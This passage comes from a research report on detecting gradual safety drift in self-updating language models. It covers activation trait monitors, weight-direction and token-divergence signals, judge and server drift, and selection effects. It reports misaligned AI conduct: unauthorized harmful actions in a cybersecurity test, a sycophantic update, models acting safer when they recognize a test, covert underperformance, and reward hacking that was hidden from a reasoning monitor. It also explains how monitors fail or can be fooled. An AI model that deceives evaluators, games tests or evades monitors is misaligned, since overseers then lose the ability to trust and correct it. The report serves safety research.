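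Leading models' actions can also diverge from their stated judgments. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions that affected real people in nine of 43 runs of a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute recreated the test in simulation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that the model often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

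Most of these studies show a gap at one moment, and a chat test could still track drift if that gap stayed constant. It would be more worrying if training changed agent behavior without a matching change in the other scores. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) found this across several fine-tuned models. Their scores fell by similar amounts on four broad tests, including TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods. But the models differed clearly in how often they misbehaved as agents.

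### Cues from the training data

Some changes appear only when a prompt resembles the data that caused them. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of general questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned.

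The difference was larger when the team mixed insecure code with harmless conversations. Even when the code made up 90% of the data, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned. When the prompt asked for the answer formatted as code, 25.0% were misaligned. Averaging across questions also hid that, on some questions, misalignment peaked at a moderate share of insecure code and then fell as the share grew.

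Dubiński and colleagues point out that someone who doesn't know the training data is unlikely to guess the right cue. But the developer of a self-updating model can save the data from every update. It could then look for this kind of change with little effort by rewriting a few safety questions to match the format and subject matter of recent training tasks.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that had done well in testing but turned out to be sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

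OpenAI explained the failure in two posts. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and that each had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

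OpenAI's pre-launch tests generally looked good, including those of the model's behavior, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and the hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk and was researching related problems.

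OpenAI trusted the favorable numbers over the testers' impressions and completed the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday the company began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

This is a good example of a disposition that had no weight in the scores that decided a launch, although the change came suddenly from one release and so wasn't slow safety regression. The user trial couldn't make up for the missing measurement because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so OpenAI was checking the model with much the same kind of signal that had helped cause the problem. OpenAI later said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process and treat problems such as deception and unreliable behavior as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good.

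### When one broad score works better

A broad score is easy to run and to compare across models, and it is good at catching widespread damage. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026), fine-tuning on harmless instructions weakened WildGuard, a model that screens text for other systems. The overall attack success rate rose from 9.2% to 17.1%, and it rose on all four tests, by 3.2 points on HarmBench and 13.0 on AdvBench. Shao and colleagues found that self-play also lowered safety scores in all 14 of their before-and-after comparisons. Any reasonable average safety score would have fallen in both cases.

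Tracking many narrow scores also creates more chances for error. Seven independent tests at the usual 5% level give at least one false alarm at 30% of checkpoints when nothing has changed. The dimension with the biggest drop also usually looks worse than it is, because luck helped make its drop the biggest. On the new questions Kaplan wrote after the preliminary run, the drop on self-interest shrank from 18 points to 12. With reasoning on, the drop on oversight shrank from 16 points to about 3.

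Whether the overall score or the separate scores are more sensitive depends on how many dimensions the loss affects. The table shows the smallest loss per affected dimension that each approach would detect with 80% power. It assumes seven independent dimensions, a standard error of 3 points for the change in each, and a total false-alarm rate of 5%. To stay within that rate, the separate scores need a stricter threshold of 2.69 standard errors.

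| Dimensions that get worse | One average score | Seven separate scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 points | 11 points |
| 2 | 11 | 8 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 7 | 3 | 6 |

A developer could test both the average and the seven separate scores by giving half of the false-alarm allowance to the average and sharing the other half among the seven scores. The smallest detectable loss would then rise by about 10% for the average and 6% for the separate scores, a small reduction in sensitivity for covering both kinds of change. An alarm on one dimension should lead to a second test with new questions before anyone relies on the size of the measured loss.

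Collecting the replies is the bigger expense. Testing seven dimensions with reasoning on and off, both in chat and with tools, produces 28 scores and takes four times as many replies. If the developer collects them all, the smallest detectable loss in a single score rises only from 11 points to 12, but it rises to about 24 if the developer spreads the original number of replies over all 28 scores.

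## Can a model's internal activity give earlier warning?

Monitoring a model's internal activity can reveal a change that its answers don't show, but it seldom warns earlier than a good behavioral test. In one study of 24 training runs in which the model became dangerous, internal monitoring raised an alarm before the model's behavior crossed the danger threshold in only four runs.

### How to find a trait direction

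As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers are the model's activations. In an 8B Llama model, each list has 4,096 of them. Many traits correspond roughly to a direction in the space of such lists, and a tester can find the direction in three steps:

1. Average the activations at one layer over replies that show the trait.
2. Average them over replies that don't.
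3. Subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length one.

If h⁺ and h⁻ are the two averages, the direction is

d = (h⁺ − h⁻)/‖h⁺ − h⁻‖.

To measure a checkpoint, the tester gives it a fixed set of prompts, averages its activations to get hₖ, and compares them with the original model's average h₀. The movement along the trait direction is

Δs = (hₖ − h₀) · d.

Suppose a layer had only two numbers. If the averages are (5, 2) with the trait and (2, −2) without it, the difference is (3, 4) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8). A checkpoint whose average moves from (1, 1) to (2, 3) has moved 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2 units along that direction. One that moves from (1, 1) to (5, −2) has moved more than twice as far overall, but its reading is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, because changes at right angles to the direction don't affect the trait reading, however large they are.

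### Persona vectors and trait-space monitoring

In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed using directions of this kind, which they call persona vectors, to monitor and control a model's character traits. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), Nghiem, Wiegreffe and colleagues rebuilt the "evil" vector for each model from 1,000 pairs of evil and helpful replies. They compared it with their own monitor, which tracks seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (acceptance of correction), sycophancy and confidence.

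Their monitor reads the activations just before the reply begins. For each trait, the team wrote five system prompts that call for it and five that call for its opposite, and paired each prompt with 30 questions, giving 150 readings on each side. They chose the layer by adding the direction to the model's activations and checking how strongly the replies changed. They measured a checkpoint by running 115 ordinary prompts that were not about the traits, such as a request to explain how neural networks learn.

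The team fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families, using LoRA, which trains a small add-on. Every ten steps, they took the seven readings and had the model answer 72 open-ended questions, which GPT-4o graded. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of the answers were misaligned. For each model, they trained a program to predict that percentage from the readings, using training runs on insecure code, harmful compliance, bad medical advice and school math.

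The team then tested the monitor on runs with three other kinds of data: risky financial advice, subtle misinformation and number sequences. The table shows the results for 468 checkpoints, 217 of them dangerous.

| What the alarm used | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| The "evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Seven unrelated concepts, such as humor and formality | 36.9% | not given here |
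| Overall size of the change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss (the model's error on its training data) | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The seven-trait monitor missed four dangerous checkpoints and flagged five safe ones. An earlier version of the paper, which set the danger threshold at 5%, reported that the monitor missed 2.2% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 2.9% of safe ones. Other ways of turning the persona vector into a prediction flagged only 8.4% of the safe checkpoints but missed about 15% of the dangerous ones.

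The pattern across traits matters more than any one reading. Two Llama runs moved almost equally far along the main axis of change, but 4.0% of the answers were misaligned in one and 29.2% in the other. The names of the traits also shouldn't be taken too literally, because the honesty reading alone caught 97% of the dangerous checkpoints even though the runs differed in much more than honesty. Nghiem and colleagues treat the seven readings as joint coordinates, not as separate measurements of seven behaviors.

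### Before the behavior, or with it?

The alarm sounded before the behavior crossed the 6% line in four of the 24 test runs that became dangerous, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterward in four. The average lead was 0.4 training steps. On risky financial advice, it was ten steps (one checkpoint) for Llama and zero for Mistral and Gemma. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend the monitor mainly as a way to screen checkpoints with little computation.

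This result arises partly because the program learned to predict misalignment at the current checkpoint. A perfect version would therefore raise the alarm exactly when the behavior crossed the threshold. A program that learned to predict misalignment 20 or 50 steps later might give earlier warning, if the readings contain that information.

The behavioral threshold is also imprecise. A checkpoint crosses it when five of its 72 answers are misaligned, and a model with a true misalignment rate of 4% would do that by chance about 16% of the time. Some of the early and late alarms may therefore reflect luck in the behavioral test. A larger test would locate the crossing more precisely and might also detect a smaller change before that point.

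All five false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous, not from the 12 that stayed safe. This is encouraging, but all 12 safe runs trained on number sequences, so they may not represent harmless training in general. Even if they do, 12 runs without a false alarm are compatible with false alarms in up to 22% of harmless runs.

### Where the monitor failed

The monitor needs examples of serious misalignment in its fitting data to detect other cases. When the team left out bad medical advice, the monitor missed 85% of the dangerous medical checkpoints for Llama and all of them for Qwen and Gemma. The headline figures come from financial advice and misinformation, which resemble the medical advice. In a later analysis that left out all harmful advice, the monitor missed only 7.6% of the dangerous checkpoints when the data included stories endorsing reckless sports, compared with 68%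 without them.

This is a problem for a developer whose model updates itself, because the data in the self-play experiments looked harmless and nobody knows in advance what kind of misalignment the updates might produce. The monitor also hasn't been tried on self-play. Nghiem and colleagues studied only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers, and they leave open whether reinforcement learning would produce the same pattern.

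Results were mixed for larger models. A monitor fitted on the four smaller models caught every dangerous checkpoint of Phi-4 14B, but the same kind of monitor missed all of Qwen 2.5 14B's. Refitting it on Qwen's own training runs reduced the misses to 16.4%.

Changing the training method also made the old monitor less reliable. When the team updated all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter, the activations moved in nearly the same direction but reached their full shift within ten steps instead of about 60. The monitor then missed about 22% of the dangerous checkpoints, mostly because its predictions were too low. A lower alarm threshold would have cut the misses to 8.9%, but the team could find that threshold only by looking at the behavioral results.

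The monitor performed worst on models that were already misaligned when training began. When fitted on runs from a safe starting model, it never raised an alarm. After refitting, it worked moderately well only when the danger threshold was raised to about 22% misaligned answers, and it still missed 21% of the dangerous checkpoints at that threshold. A developer who starts monitoring late could therefore get repeated safe readings from a model that is already unsafe.

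### Kaplan's test of the same code

Kaplan used the team's published code on the models fine-tuned with different shares of harmful medical advice. The readings come from one layer of each model, with reasoning off. In the table, each figure for Qwen3.5-9B is a percentage of the shift between the models trained on 0% and 100% harmful data. The last column shows behavioral drift on self-interest on the same scale.

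| Harmful share | Power-seeking reading | Harmlessness reading | Self-interest drift, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 54% | 11% |
| 50% | 49% | 81% | 35% |
| 75% | 71% | 101% | 71% |
| 90% | 94% | 96% | 84% |
| Difference between two seeds | 16% | 2% | not on this scale |

With reasoning on, the model's answers showed almost none of this change until the data was 90% harmful, so the internal readings were far more sensitive than the default behavioral test. With reasoning off, most of that advantage disappeared. At 25% harmful data, the power-seeking reading had moved little more than it varied between two training runs on identical data, and the behavioral drift was also too small to establish, but both changes were clear at 50%.

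Harmlessness might be an exception. At 25% harmful, it had already made more than half of its full shift, far more than the two-point difference between seeds. But Kaplan considers its percentages the noisiest because its full shift is the smallest, and the seed difference comes from a single pair of runs. It also stopped rising after 75%, so it couldn't have detected further worsening beyond that point.

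These are also finished models trained on different data mixtures, not successive checkpoints of one model. Comparing them shows how much harmful data it takes to change each measurement, but not how many updates in advance a monitor would give warning.

The larger problem is that harmless training also moves the readings. Correct medical advice shifted Qwen's power-seeking reading about twice as much as harmful content then added, although the model didn't behave in a more self-interested way. Kaplan's units are thousandths of the typical length of the original model's activations. In these units, fully harmful data added 43 to the shift from correct advice, which was therefore roughly 86. Data that was 25% harmful added only 9. Someone comparing that model with the original would see a shift of about 95 instead of 86, and would have little reason to suspect that some of the data was harmful.

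A matched control trained on harmless data removes most of this confusion, but not the variation between training runs. On some traits, readings from two runs that differed only in their random seed were up to about 20% of the full shift apart. Changing the selection of test prompts moved the readings by only 1 to 3%. An error bar based on the prompts would therefore make a reading look very precise while including almost none of the variation between harmless runs.

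Nghiem and colleagues offer some evidence that combining the traits helps. They trained models on either reckless or careful sports stories, using the same prompts for both. The careful stories moved Llama's readings 72% as far as the reckless ones, but the monitor predicted only 21% as much misalignment. Across all four models, it wrongly flagged two of 216 safe checkpoints, but it missed four of Qwen's eight dangerous ones.

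### The first words of an answer

Another signal requires no trait labels. In the self-distillation experiments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared the probabilities that the original and updated models gave to each possible next token on SORRY-Bench. They measured the gap with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they separate. One common form is

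KL = Σ p₀(w) log(p₀(w)/pₙ(w)),

where p₀(w) and pₙ(w) are the probabilities of token w under the original model and the model after n updates.

For Qwen3 14B trained with the cue "Excellent", the divergence grew with each pass through the training prompts. It was concentrated in the first few tokens of the answer, which usually determine whether a model refuses or helps. This fits earlier evidence that safety training mainly changes the opening of a reply.

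In principle, such a measure could change before any refusal disappears. Suppose the original model opens with a refusal 99% of the time and otherwise with an offer of help. The divergence is 0.02 if the refusal probability falls to 95%, and 0.46 if it falls to 60%. A test that always takes the most likely word would miss both changes, because a refusal is still the most likely opening.

The divergence doesn't show whether the model has become more or less safe. A model whose refusal probability rises from 60% to 99% would have a divergence of 1.18, much larger than in either example. Rewording the same refusal would raise it too. A tester could track the total probability of openings that usually lead to a refusal, but would have to decide which openings to include.

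Abdel Sadek and colleagues used the divergence to explore why their models became unsafe, and did not test it as an alarm. Their curves suggest it could work as one, but the paper gives no threshold or lead time.

### Weights that move toward danger

A tester can also look at the weights. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a "danger direction" by fine-tuning a copy of the original model on harmful data and subtracting the original weights. They built a "safety direction" in a similar way from data that rewards safe answers. Adding more of the danger direction to the original weights made the model steadily less safe, which confirms that the direction affects behavior.

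They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 examples from Dolly, an ordinary instruction dataset, and measured how far the weights had moved:

p(t) = (θₜ − θ₀) · V/‖V‖,

where θ₀ and θₜ are the weights at the start and at step t, and V is the danger direction. This is cumulative movement from the original, so many small steps in the same direction add up.

The weights' movement toward danger rose quickly from 0 to about 6, while a safety score from another model fell only from 5.0 to 4.0. Then the movement slowed, and the score dropped below 1.0. Movement along the safety direction stayed close to zero throughout. Most of the movement toward danger therefore came before most of the safety loss, which is the best evidence here for an early warning.

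This is still one illustrative training run, and the score had already dropped by a point by the end of the early phase, which a sensitive behavioral test might have caught. Someone watching the weights would also need to know that 6 was close to the edge, and could easily have mistaken the slowing movement for a good sign.

This measure needs labels, since the directions come from datasets that people have marked as harmful or safe. The two directions also come from different training methods. The danger direction and the Dolly run both came from supervised fine-tuning, so some of their agreement may reflect the shared method rather than danger. Before a monitor could rely on this measure, Wang and colleagues would need to show how far an update that preserves safety moves along the danger direction.

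Measuring how far the weights have moved is much less informative than measuring internal activity. In tests by Nghiem and colleagues, an alarm based on the total size of the LoRA update missed half of the dangerous checkpoints. An alarm that used the size of the update in each layer separately missed 17.1% of them and wrongly flagged 10.8% of safe checkpoints.

### Who can take these readings?

A company can take all of these readings on its own models, and anyone can on a model with public weights. Outside evaluators of closed models usually can't, as Kaplan points out, and neither can a customer who only sends prompts and receives text. The first-token measure requires less access, just word probabilities from both the original and the new version.

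Evaluators who can't read a model's internal activity can get much of the same information by switching its reasoning off, at least for the one reasoning model Kaplan tested. Some products don't let outsiders do this.

For a developer, the trait monitor's main advantage is that it takes less work to run than behavioral tests. Once it is ready, each checkpoint only has to process 115 prompts, with no replies to generate or grade. A loop that produces a new version every few hours could take readings at every checkpoint and run the full behavioral tests only when the readings look unusual. Preparing the monitor takes more work. Nghiem and colleagues used 12 training runs per model, with behavioral tests at 13 checkpoints in each.

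Reading activations on ordinary prompts also gives a model less opportunity to recognize a safety test and adjust its answers. But Nghiem and colleagues did not test models that deliberately hide their behavior, or backdoors triggered by a rare phrase. Such a backdoor might not change the model's activations on 115 everyday prompts.

### Does a direction stay valid after many updates?

A direction found in the original model is useful only while it still corresponds to the same trait. Liu and colleagues' method for preserving safety during self-play relies on similar stability. At the start of training, they identify a "safety circuit" made up of less than 2% of the model's internal features, and they use the same features throughout. They justify this by citing earlier work in which circuits mostly survived fine-tuning.

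The method penalizes changes to the circuit, so its success can't show that the circuit would stay valid in a model free to change. A monitor would have to work on such a model, because monitoring doesn't restrict how the model changes.

The trait directions were more stable than the alarm thresholds. Harmful training moved the activations in much the same direction across LoRA adapters of very different sizes and with full fine-tuning. But the threshold needed adjusting even when the team only paraphrased the prompts that define the traits. At the old threshold, the miss rate rose from 1.8% to 8.8%.

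Long training is harder still to monitor. Over 626 steps on the harmless Alpaca examples, the readings drifted so far that an alarm based on distance along the main axis flagged about 69% of the checkpoints. A running total would make this worse because it would add up the harmless drift. The team fixed this by including the step number and adding a long harmless run to the data used for fitting. The new alarm caught every dangerous checkpoint in equally long runs on financial advice and flagged at most 2.8% of the harmless checkpoints for any model. A version that used all seven traits and the step number flagged 95% of the harmless checkpoints for Llama.

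Even 626 steps is short compared with a loop that runs for months, and those runs used fixed data. Nobody has yet followed a trait direction through dozens of self-applied updates and checked after each one whether it still predicts behavior.

A developer could find the directions again in a recent checkpoint and compare them with the originals. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. In an unchanged model, directions found using only some of the trait prompts had an average cosine of 0.94 with those found using the full set, so a value near that is no sign of trouble. If the value were much lower, the developer would need to recalibrate the old readings against behavior. A high value isn't enough reason to trust the readings, because the amount of movement that signals danger can change even if the direction stays the same.

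## How can a changed model be told from a changed test?

A tester can tell a changed model from a changed test by remeasuring something fixed, such as the original model's saved replies. If those replies now get a different score, the judge that scores them has changed. Scores can also shift because the model runs on a different server or has become better at recognizing tests. The hardest case is a test that helps decide which updates the developer keeps, because its score can stay high while the model becomes less safe.

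### When the judge changes

Many testers use a commercial model as the judge, and its provider can update it without notice. A stricter judge makes an unchanged model look less safe, and a more lenient one can hide a real loss. *Who Drifted* presents a method for separating changes in the judge from changes in the model. Before monitoring starts, people score a fixed set of items, called anchors. The current judge then rescores a randomly chosen anchor at regular intervals, and the monitor records the gap

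g = (y − h + 1)/2,

where y is the judge's score and h is the human score, both between 0 and 1. A gap of 0.5 means that they agree. The judge doesn't have to agree with people, as long as it disagrees by the same amount as it did at the start. The anchors and their human scores never change, so only a change in the judge can move the average gap.

One e-process, the betting method described earlier, bets that this gap has moved. Another bets that the scores of the model's new replies have fallen. A rule then turns the two alarms into a verdict:

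- If neither alarm sounds, nothing has changed.
- If the anchor alarm sounds first, or within a set waiting period after the other alarm, the judge has changed.
- If only the alarm for new replies sounds, or the anchor alarm comes after the waiting period, the model has changed.

The waiting period is necessary because a stricter judge also lowers the scores of new replies. The alarm for those scores may go off before the judge has rescored enough anchors, and without a waiting period the rule would wrongly attribute the drop to the model.

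The main experiments used streams of 1,200 chatbot replies, with a change after the 300th. The judge rescored one of 200 anchors after every five replies. When the judge switched from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, the monitor detected the change in all 60 runs, typically about 500 replies later. On a second dataset of text summaries, it detected the same switch in 50 of 60 runs. With 50 anchors and one rescoring every 20 replies, it detected the switch in four of 60 runs on each dataset.

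The monitor never attributed this switch to the model, but this is partly because the new judge was more lenient and the alarm for new replies responds only to falling scores. A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test. With a waiting period of 50 replies, the rule wrongly identified the model as the cause in 29 of 120 runs. Extending the period to 300 replies reduced these errors to ten. On the summaries, where the strict prompt lowered scores more and was therefore easier to detect, the errors fell from five to zero.

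The common alternative compares a rolling window of recent gaps with the baseline after every new score. This gave false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams and on 67% of the unchanged summary streams. In 16 of 60 runs with a real change, the alarm sounded before the change happened. The anchor method gave a false alarm in two of 60 unchanged runs on each dataset.

When the monitor attributes a change to the judge, the model may have become worse too. In half of the 120 strict-prompt runs, the model's replies had also become worse, and the rule is designed to attribute the change to the judge in that case because the judge's scores are no longer reliable. The tester then has to restore the old judge, or recalibrate the new one, and measure the model again. The monitor can also miss a real decline. In the 60 runs where only the model had become worse, it attributed the change to the model in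 41 and to the judge in two, and detected no change in 17.

The method pools anchors from all topics, so it could fail to detect a judge that had become lenient only about fraud. People's standards may also change, and then someone would have to relabel the anchors. The experiments measured the quality of chatbot replies and summaries, so nobody knows how many anchors a test of refusals would need.

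Fixed anchors also can't show how an unchanged judge handles a new style of reply, such as the warnings before compliance described earlier. People could check this by labeling a few dozen of the newest replies.

A developer can avoid most of this work by using a judge with public weights and never updating it. If the developer has to replace the judge, it can rescore the original model's saved replies with the new one. Because the replies are identical, any difference in the refusal rate comes from the judges. Human labels are still useful for checking which judge is more accurate.

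### When a model grades itself

When a self-updating model grades its own safety, the judge changes with each checkpoint. A fixed judge's errors mostly cancel when checkpoints are compared, but a changing judge may make different errors each time.

Suppose that a share u of the model's replies is unsafe and that the judge recognizes a share r of those. If the judge never mislabels a safe reply, the measured rate of unsafe replies is

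u × r.

Suppose each version of a model judges its own replies. If the original gives 4% unsafe replies and recognizes 90% of them, the measured unsafe rate is 3.6%. If a later version gives 8% unsafe replies but recognizes only 45% of them, the measured rate is the same. If a frozen copy of the original judged both versions and still recognized 90% of unsafe replies, the measured rate for the later version would be 7.2%.

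A model's replies and its grading could easily change together, because the same weights produce both. A model that no longer treats help with fraud as harmful may both give that help and approve of it. Anchors would reveal the change in grading, but because the judge is also the model being tested, that change would be a warning about the model too.

The original model can remain a useful judge even after later versions become more capable. Kaplan argues that a judge for drift has to understand alignment well enough to rate an answer, but doesn't have to be as capable as the model it rates. The original model would still miss any change that fell entirely within its blind spots.

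### When the server changes

The same weights can get different scores on different servers. Kaplan ran the unmodified Qwen model on several server instances, and its scores varied by up to about 3 points. Some of that variation may be chance, since the differences were only narrowly significant and stopped being significant when Kaplan excluded replies based on a misreading of the question.

Even so, three points is as much as the model in the earlier example loses in ten updates. If a move to a new server lowered every score by that much, a CUSUM with the settings described earlier would raise a false alarm after about three tests. A move that raised every score by three points would hide the losses from the first ten updates.

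Running the original and the new version side by side on the same server removes most of this problem, and Kaplan did so in the experiments with reasoning off. But rerunning the original at every checkpoint doubles the number of replies to collect and adds the original's sampling error to each comparison. An approach that needs fewer replies is to rerun the original many times only when the hardware, software or settings change, and use the average as the new baseline.

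These checks can show how much of a drop comes from each cause. In the following invented example, the judge and the server have both changed since monitoring began, and the refusal rate has fallen from 95% to 88%.

| Model | Server | Judge | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | old | old | 95% |
| Original, same saved replies | old | new | 92% |
| Original, new replies | new | new | 91% |
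| New version | new | new | 88% |

The new judge accounts for three points, the server for one and the model for three. The estimate for the judge is the most precise because both judges scored the same replies. With 500 prompts, the one-point server effect would be no larger than noise, so the tester should repeat the server test before relying on it.

### When the model recognizes a test

A model that behaves better when it recognizes a test can become less safe without a matching fall in its score. If it recognizes a share q of the test prompts, its score is

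s = qa + (1 − q)b,

where a is its refusal rate on prompts it recognizes as tests and b is its rate on the others.

Suppose a model recognizes half the prompts in a safety evaluation as tests. It refuses 98% of those and 90% of the rest, for a score of 94%. A later version recognizes 90% of the prompts as tests and still refuses 98% of those, but it refuses only 70% of the rest. Its score rises to 95.2%, even though it is three times as likely to help with harmful requests that it doesn't recognize as tests.

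Recognition also makes a test less sensitive when q stays the same, because the drift shows only on unrecognized prompts. If a model always recognizes 90% of the prompts, a 20-point fall in b lowers the score by two points.

Newer models appear to recognize tests more often. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator quoted by the AI news site Transformer, reported higher rates of evaluation awareness in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Apollo concluded that the model's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way. OpenAI wrote that it would probably be unable to catch the model deliberately and covertly underperforming.

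OpenAI expanded the discussion of limitations in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it. The revised card says that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should interpret the results alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

Kaplan looked for this problem in the value probes and found no sign that it had affected the results. Two judges rated how much each probe looked like a test, and the average was 6 out of 7. Across the 30 self-interest questions, answers to the ones that looked most like tests drifted no less than answers to the others. But if nearly all the probes look like tests, comparing them with one another can't show how the model would answer a real user, and Kaplan had no questions from real users to compare them with.

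Kaplan also counted how often the model's written reasoning mentioned being tested. The original model and the versions trained on medical advice mentioned it on 11 to 15% of the probes. The figure rose to 75% when the prompt contained 100 harmful medical exchanges, a condition that produced no drift. Kaplan sees this as limiting the concern, but the model may have answered safely because it thought it was being tested.

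Other evidence is mixed. Kaplan cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' behavior changes little when they say they are being tested. Kaplan also cites Hua and colleagues, who in 2025 trained a model to behave differently during tests, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. Their work shows that a model can behave differently when tested and that someone with access to its activations may be able to uncover this.

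A monitor can track how often the model mentions testing at each checkpoint, alongside the safety score. If mentions rise while the score holds steady, the score is weaker evidence of safety than before. The count can include false matches, as when Kaplan's first word list picked up cases where the model was only "evaluating" its options. It also misses cases where the model recognizes a test but doesn't write that down. Harmful requests drawn unpredictably from real use would be a better check because they contain fewer clues that they are part of a test.

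### When the test decides which updates survive

Choosing between updates by their test scores favors updates that happen to suit the test's prompts, and this can hide a steady decline in safety.

The model in the earlier example starts with a 95% refusal rate and loses 0.3 points per update. Suppose each update also randomly changes its answers to the 500 test prompts in ways that don't carry over to other requests. The resulting change in the test score has a standard deviation of 0.3 points, or one to two prompts. The developer trains five candidate updates each time and keeps the one with the highest score.

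The best of five random draws is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen update gains about 0.35 points on the test from luck. That slightly more than offsets the real loss of 0.3 points. After 30 updates, the refusal rate on the test is about 96.5%, while the rate on other harmful requests has fallen to 86%. This can happen without the model recognizing the test or anyone intending it.

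Rejecting only the updates that fail a test selects less strongly than choosing the best of five, and it is often sensible. OpenAI, for example, introduced an alignment evaluation that can block internal use of GPT-6 Astra and similar models. A company that makes such a decision a few times a year selects only weakly for passing the test, but a loop that produces a version every five hours would make about 1,750 a year.

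### An accidental penalty at Google

The effect can be much stronger when training directly rewards the signal that a monitor reads. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for reward hacking apply to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task properly.

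Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, the model used hacking-related terms 61% less often in its reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks increased by the same proportion as those features, the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled.

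Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have reported a large improvement. In a comparable run that didn't penalize the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. It was a small run that didn't contribute to any production model, so the size of the effect may be different in other models. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

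A developer of a self-updating system could make the same kind of comparison by running one copy of the loop in which the safety score influences training and another in which it doesn't. If the scores rise only in the first copy while an independent measure gets worse, the pressure on the score has probably made the test less reliable. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) introduced a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which might help find the cause.

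### Could undetected drift build up indefinitely?

*Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* (Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, 2025), published on the Redwood Research Blog, examines a more general version of this worry. Its Alignment Drift Hypothesis is that an initially aligned AI system will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if the developer selects for alignment with fixed and unreliable metrics. A system may drift again each time the developer catches and corrects its misalignment, and any misalignment the metrics miss goes uncorrected, so undetected misalignment accumulates.

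Clymer and colleagues simulated this with 10,000 agents. Each agent had its own probability of becoming misaligned at each step, and its misalignment was either detectable or undetectable. The simulation removed detectably misaligned agents and replaced them with aligned ones whose traits came from the current population.

Alignment declined only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, so about as much was lost between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100. The decline slowed because agents that drifted quickly were usually caught early, leaving mostly slow drifters. When the starting population had few slow drifters, much more undetected misalignment built up before the decline slowed.

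A second simulation trained a single model on the output of a misalignment detector. Each time the detector found a problem, training made the model a little more aligned and the detector a little less accurate. Eventually the detector rated a badly misaligned model as almost perfectly aligned. But when fooling the detector also made the model worse at its tasks, alignment no longer fell to zero. One reader replied that a good detector should be one a model can evade only by becoming less capable.

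Clymer and colleagues think their hypothesis is probably false for current AI agents and may be wrong or harmless for later ones. It holds only if there are far more ways for a model to be secretly misaligned than aligned, and if training can move a model from one state to the other without a loss of performance. Nobody has tested either claim. When the team fine-tuned a 70B Llama 3 model on ordinary instructions, its tendency to take illegal, self-protective actions hardly changed. In GPT-4o mini, that tendency rose and then fell.

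Another reader argued that damage to a model's safety training would probably return it to its earlier behavior, which might be incoherent and bad, but wouldn't give it misaligned goals. That is a reasonable objection to the idea that drift produces models that secretly scheme. It is less reassuring about refusals, because the self-play experiments show that a model can lose them without having a hidden goal. For slow safety regression, the useful part of the argument is that a fixed test removes only the failures it can detect.

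### A sealed test set

The best protection against selection is a second, sealed test set. The developer keeps its prompts and results out of the loop's training data and never uses its scores to choose between updates. In the best-of-five example, the open test would show a gain of 1.5 points over 30 updates, while a sealed test with 500 prompts would show a loss of about nine points. The difference is nearly five standard errors, so checking the sealed test once would very likely expose the problem.

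A sealed test loses some of its value each time its result affects a decision. If the results could lead the developer to any of M final versions, chance can raise the chosen version's score by an average of at most about

√(2 ln M)

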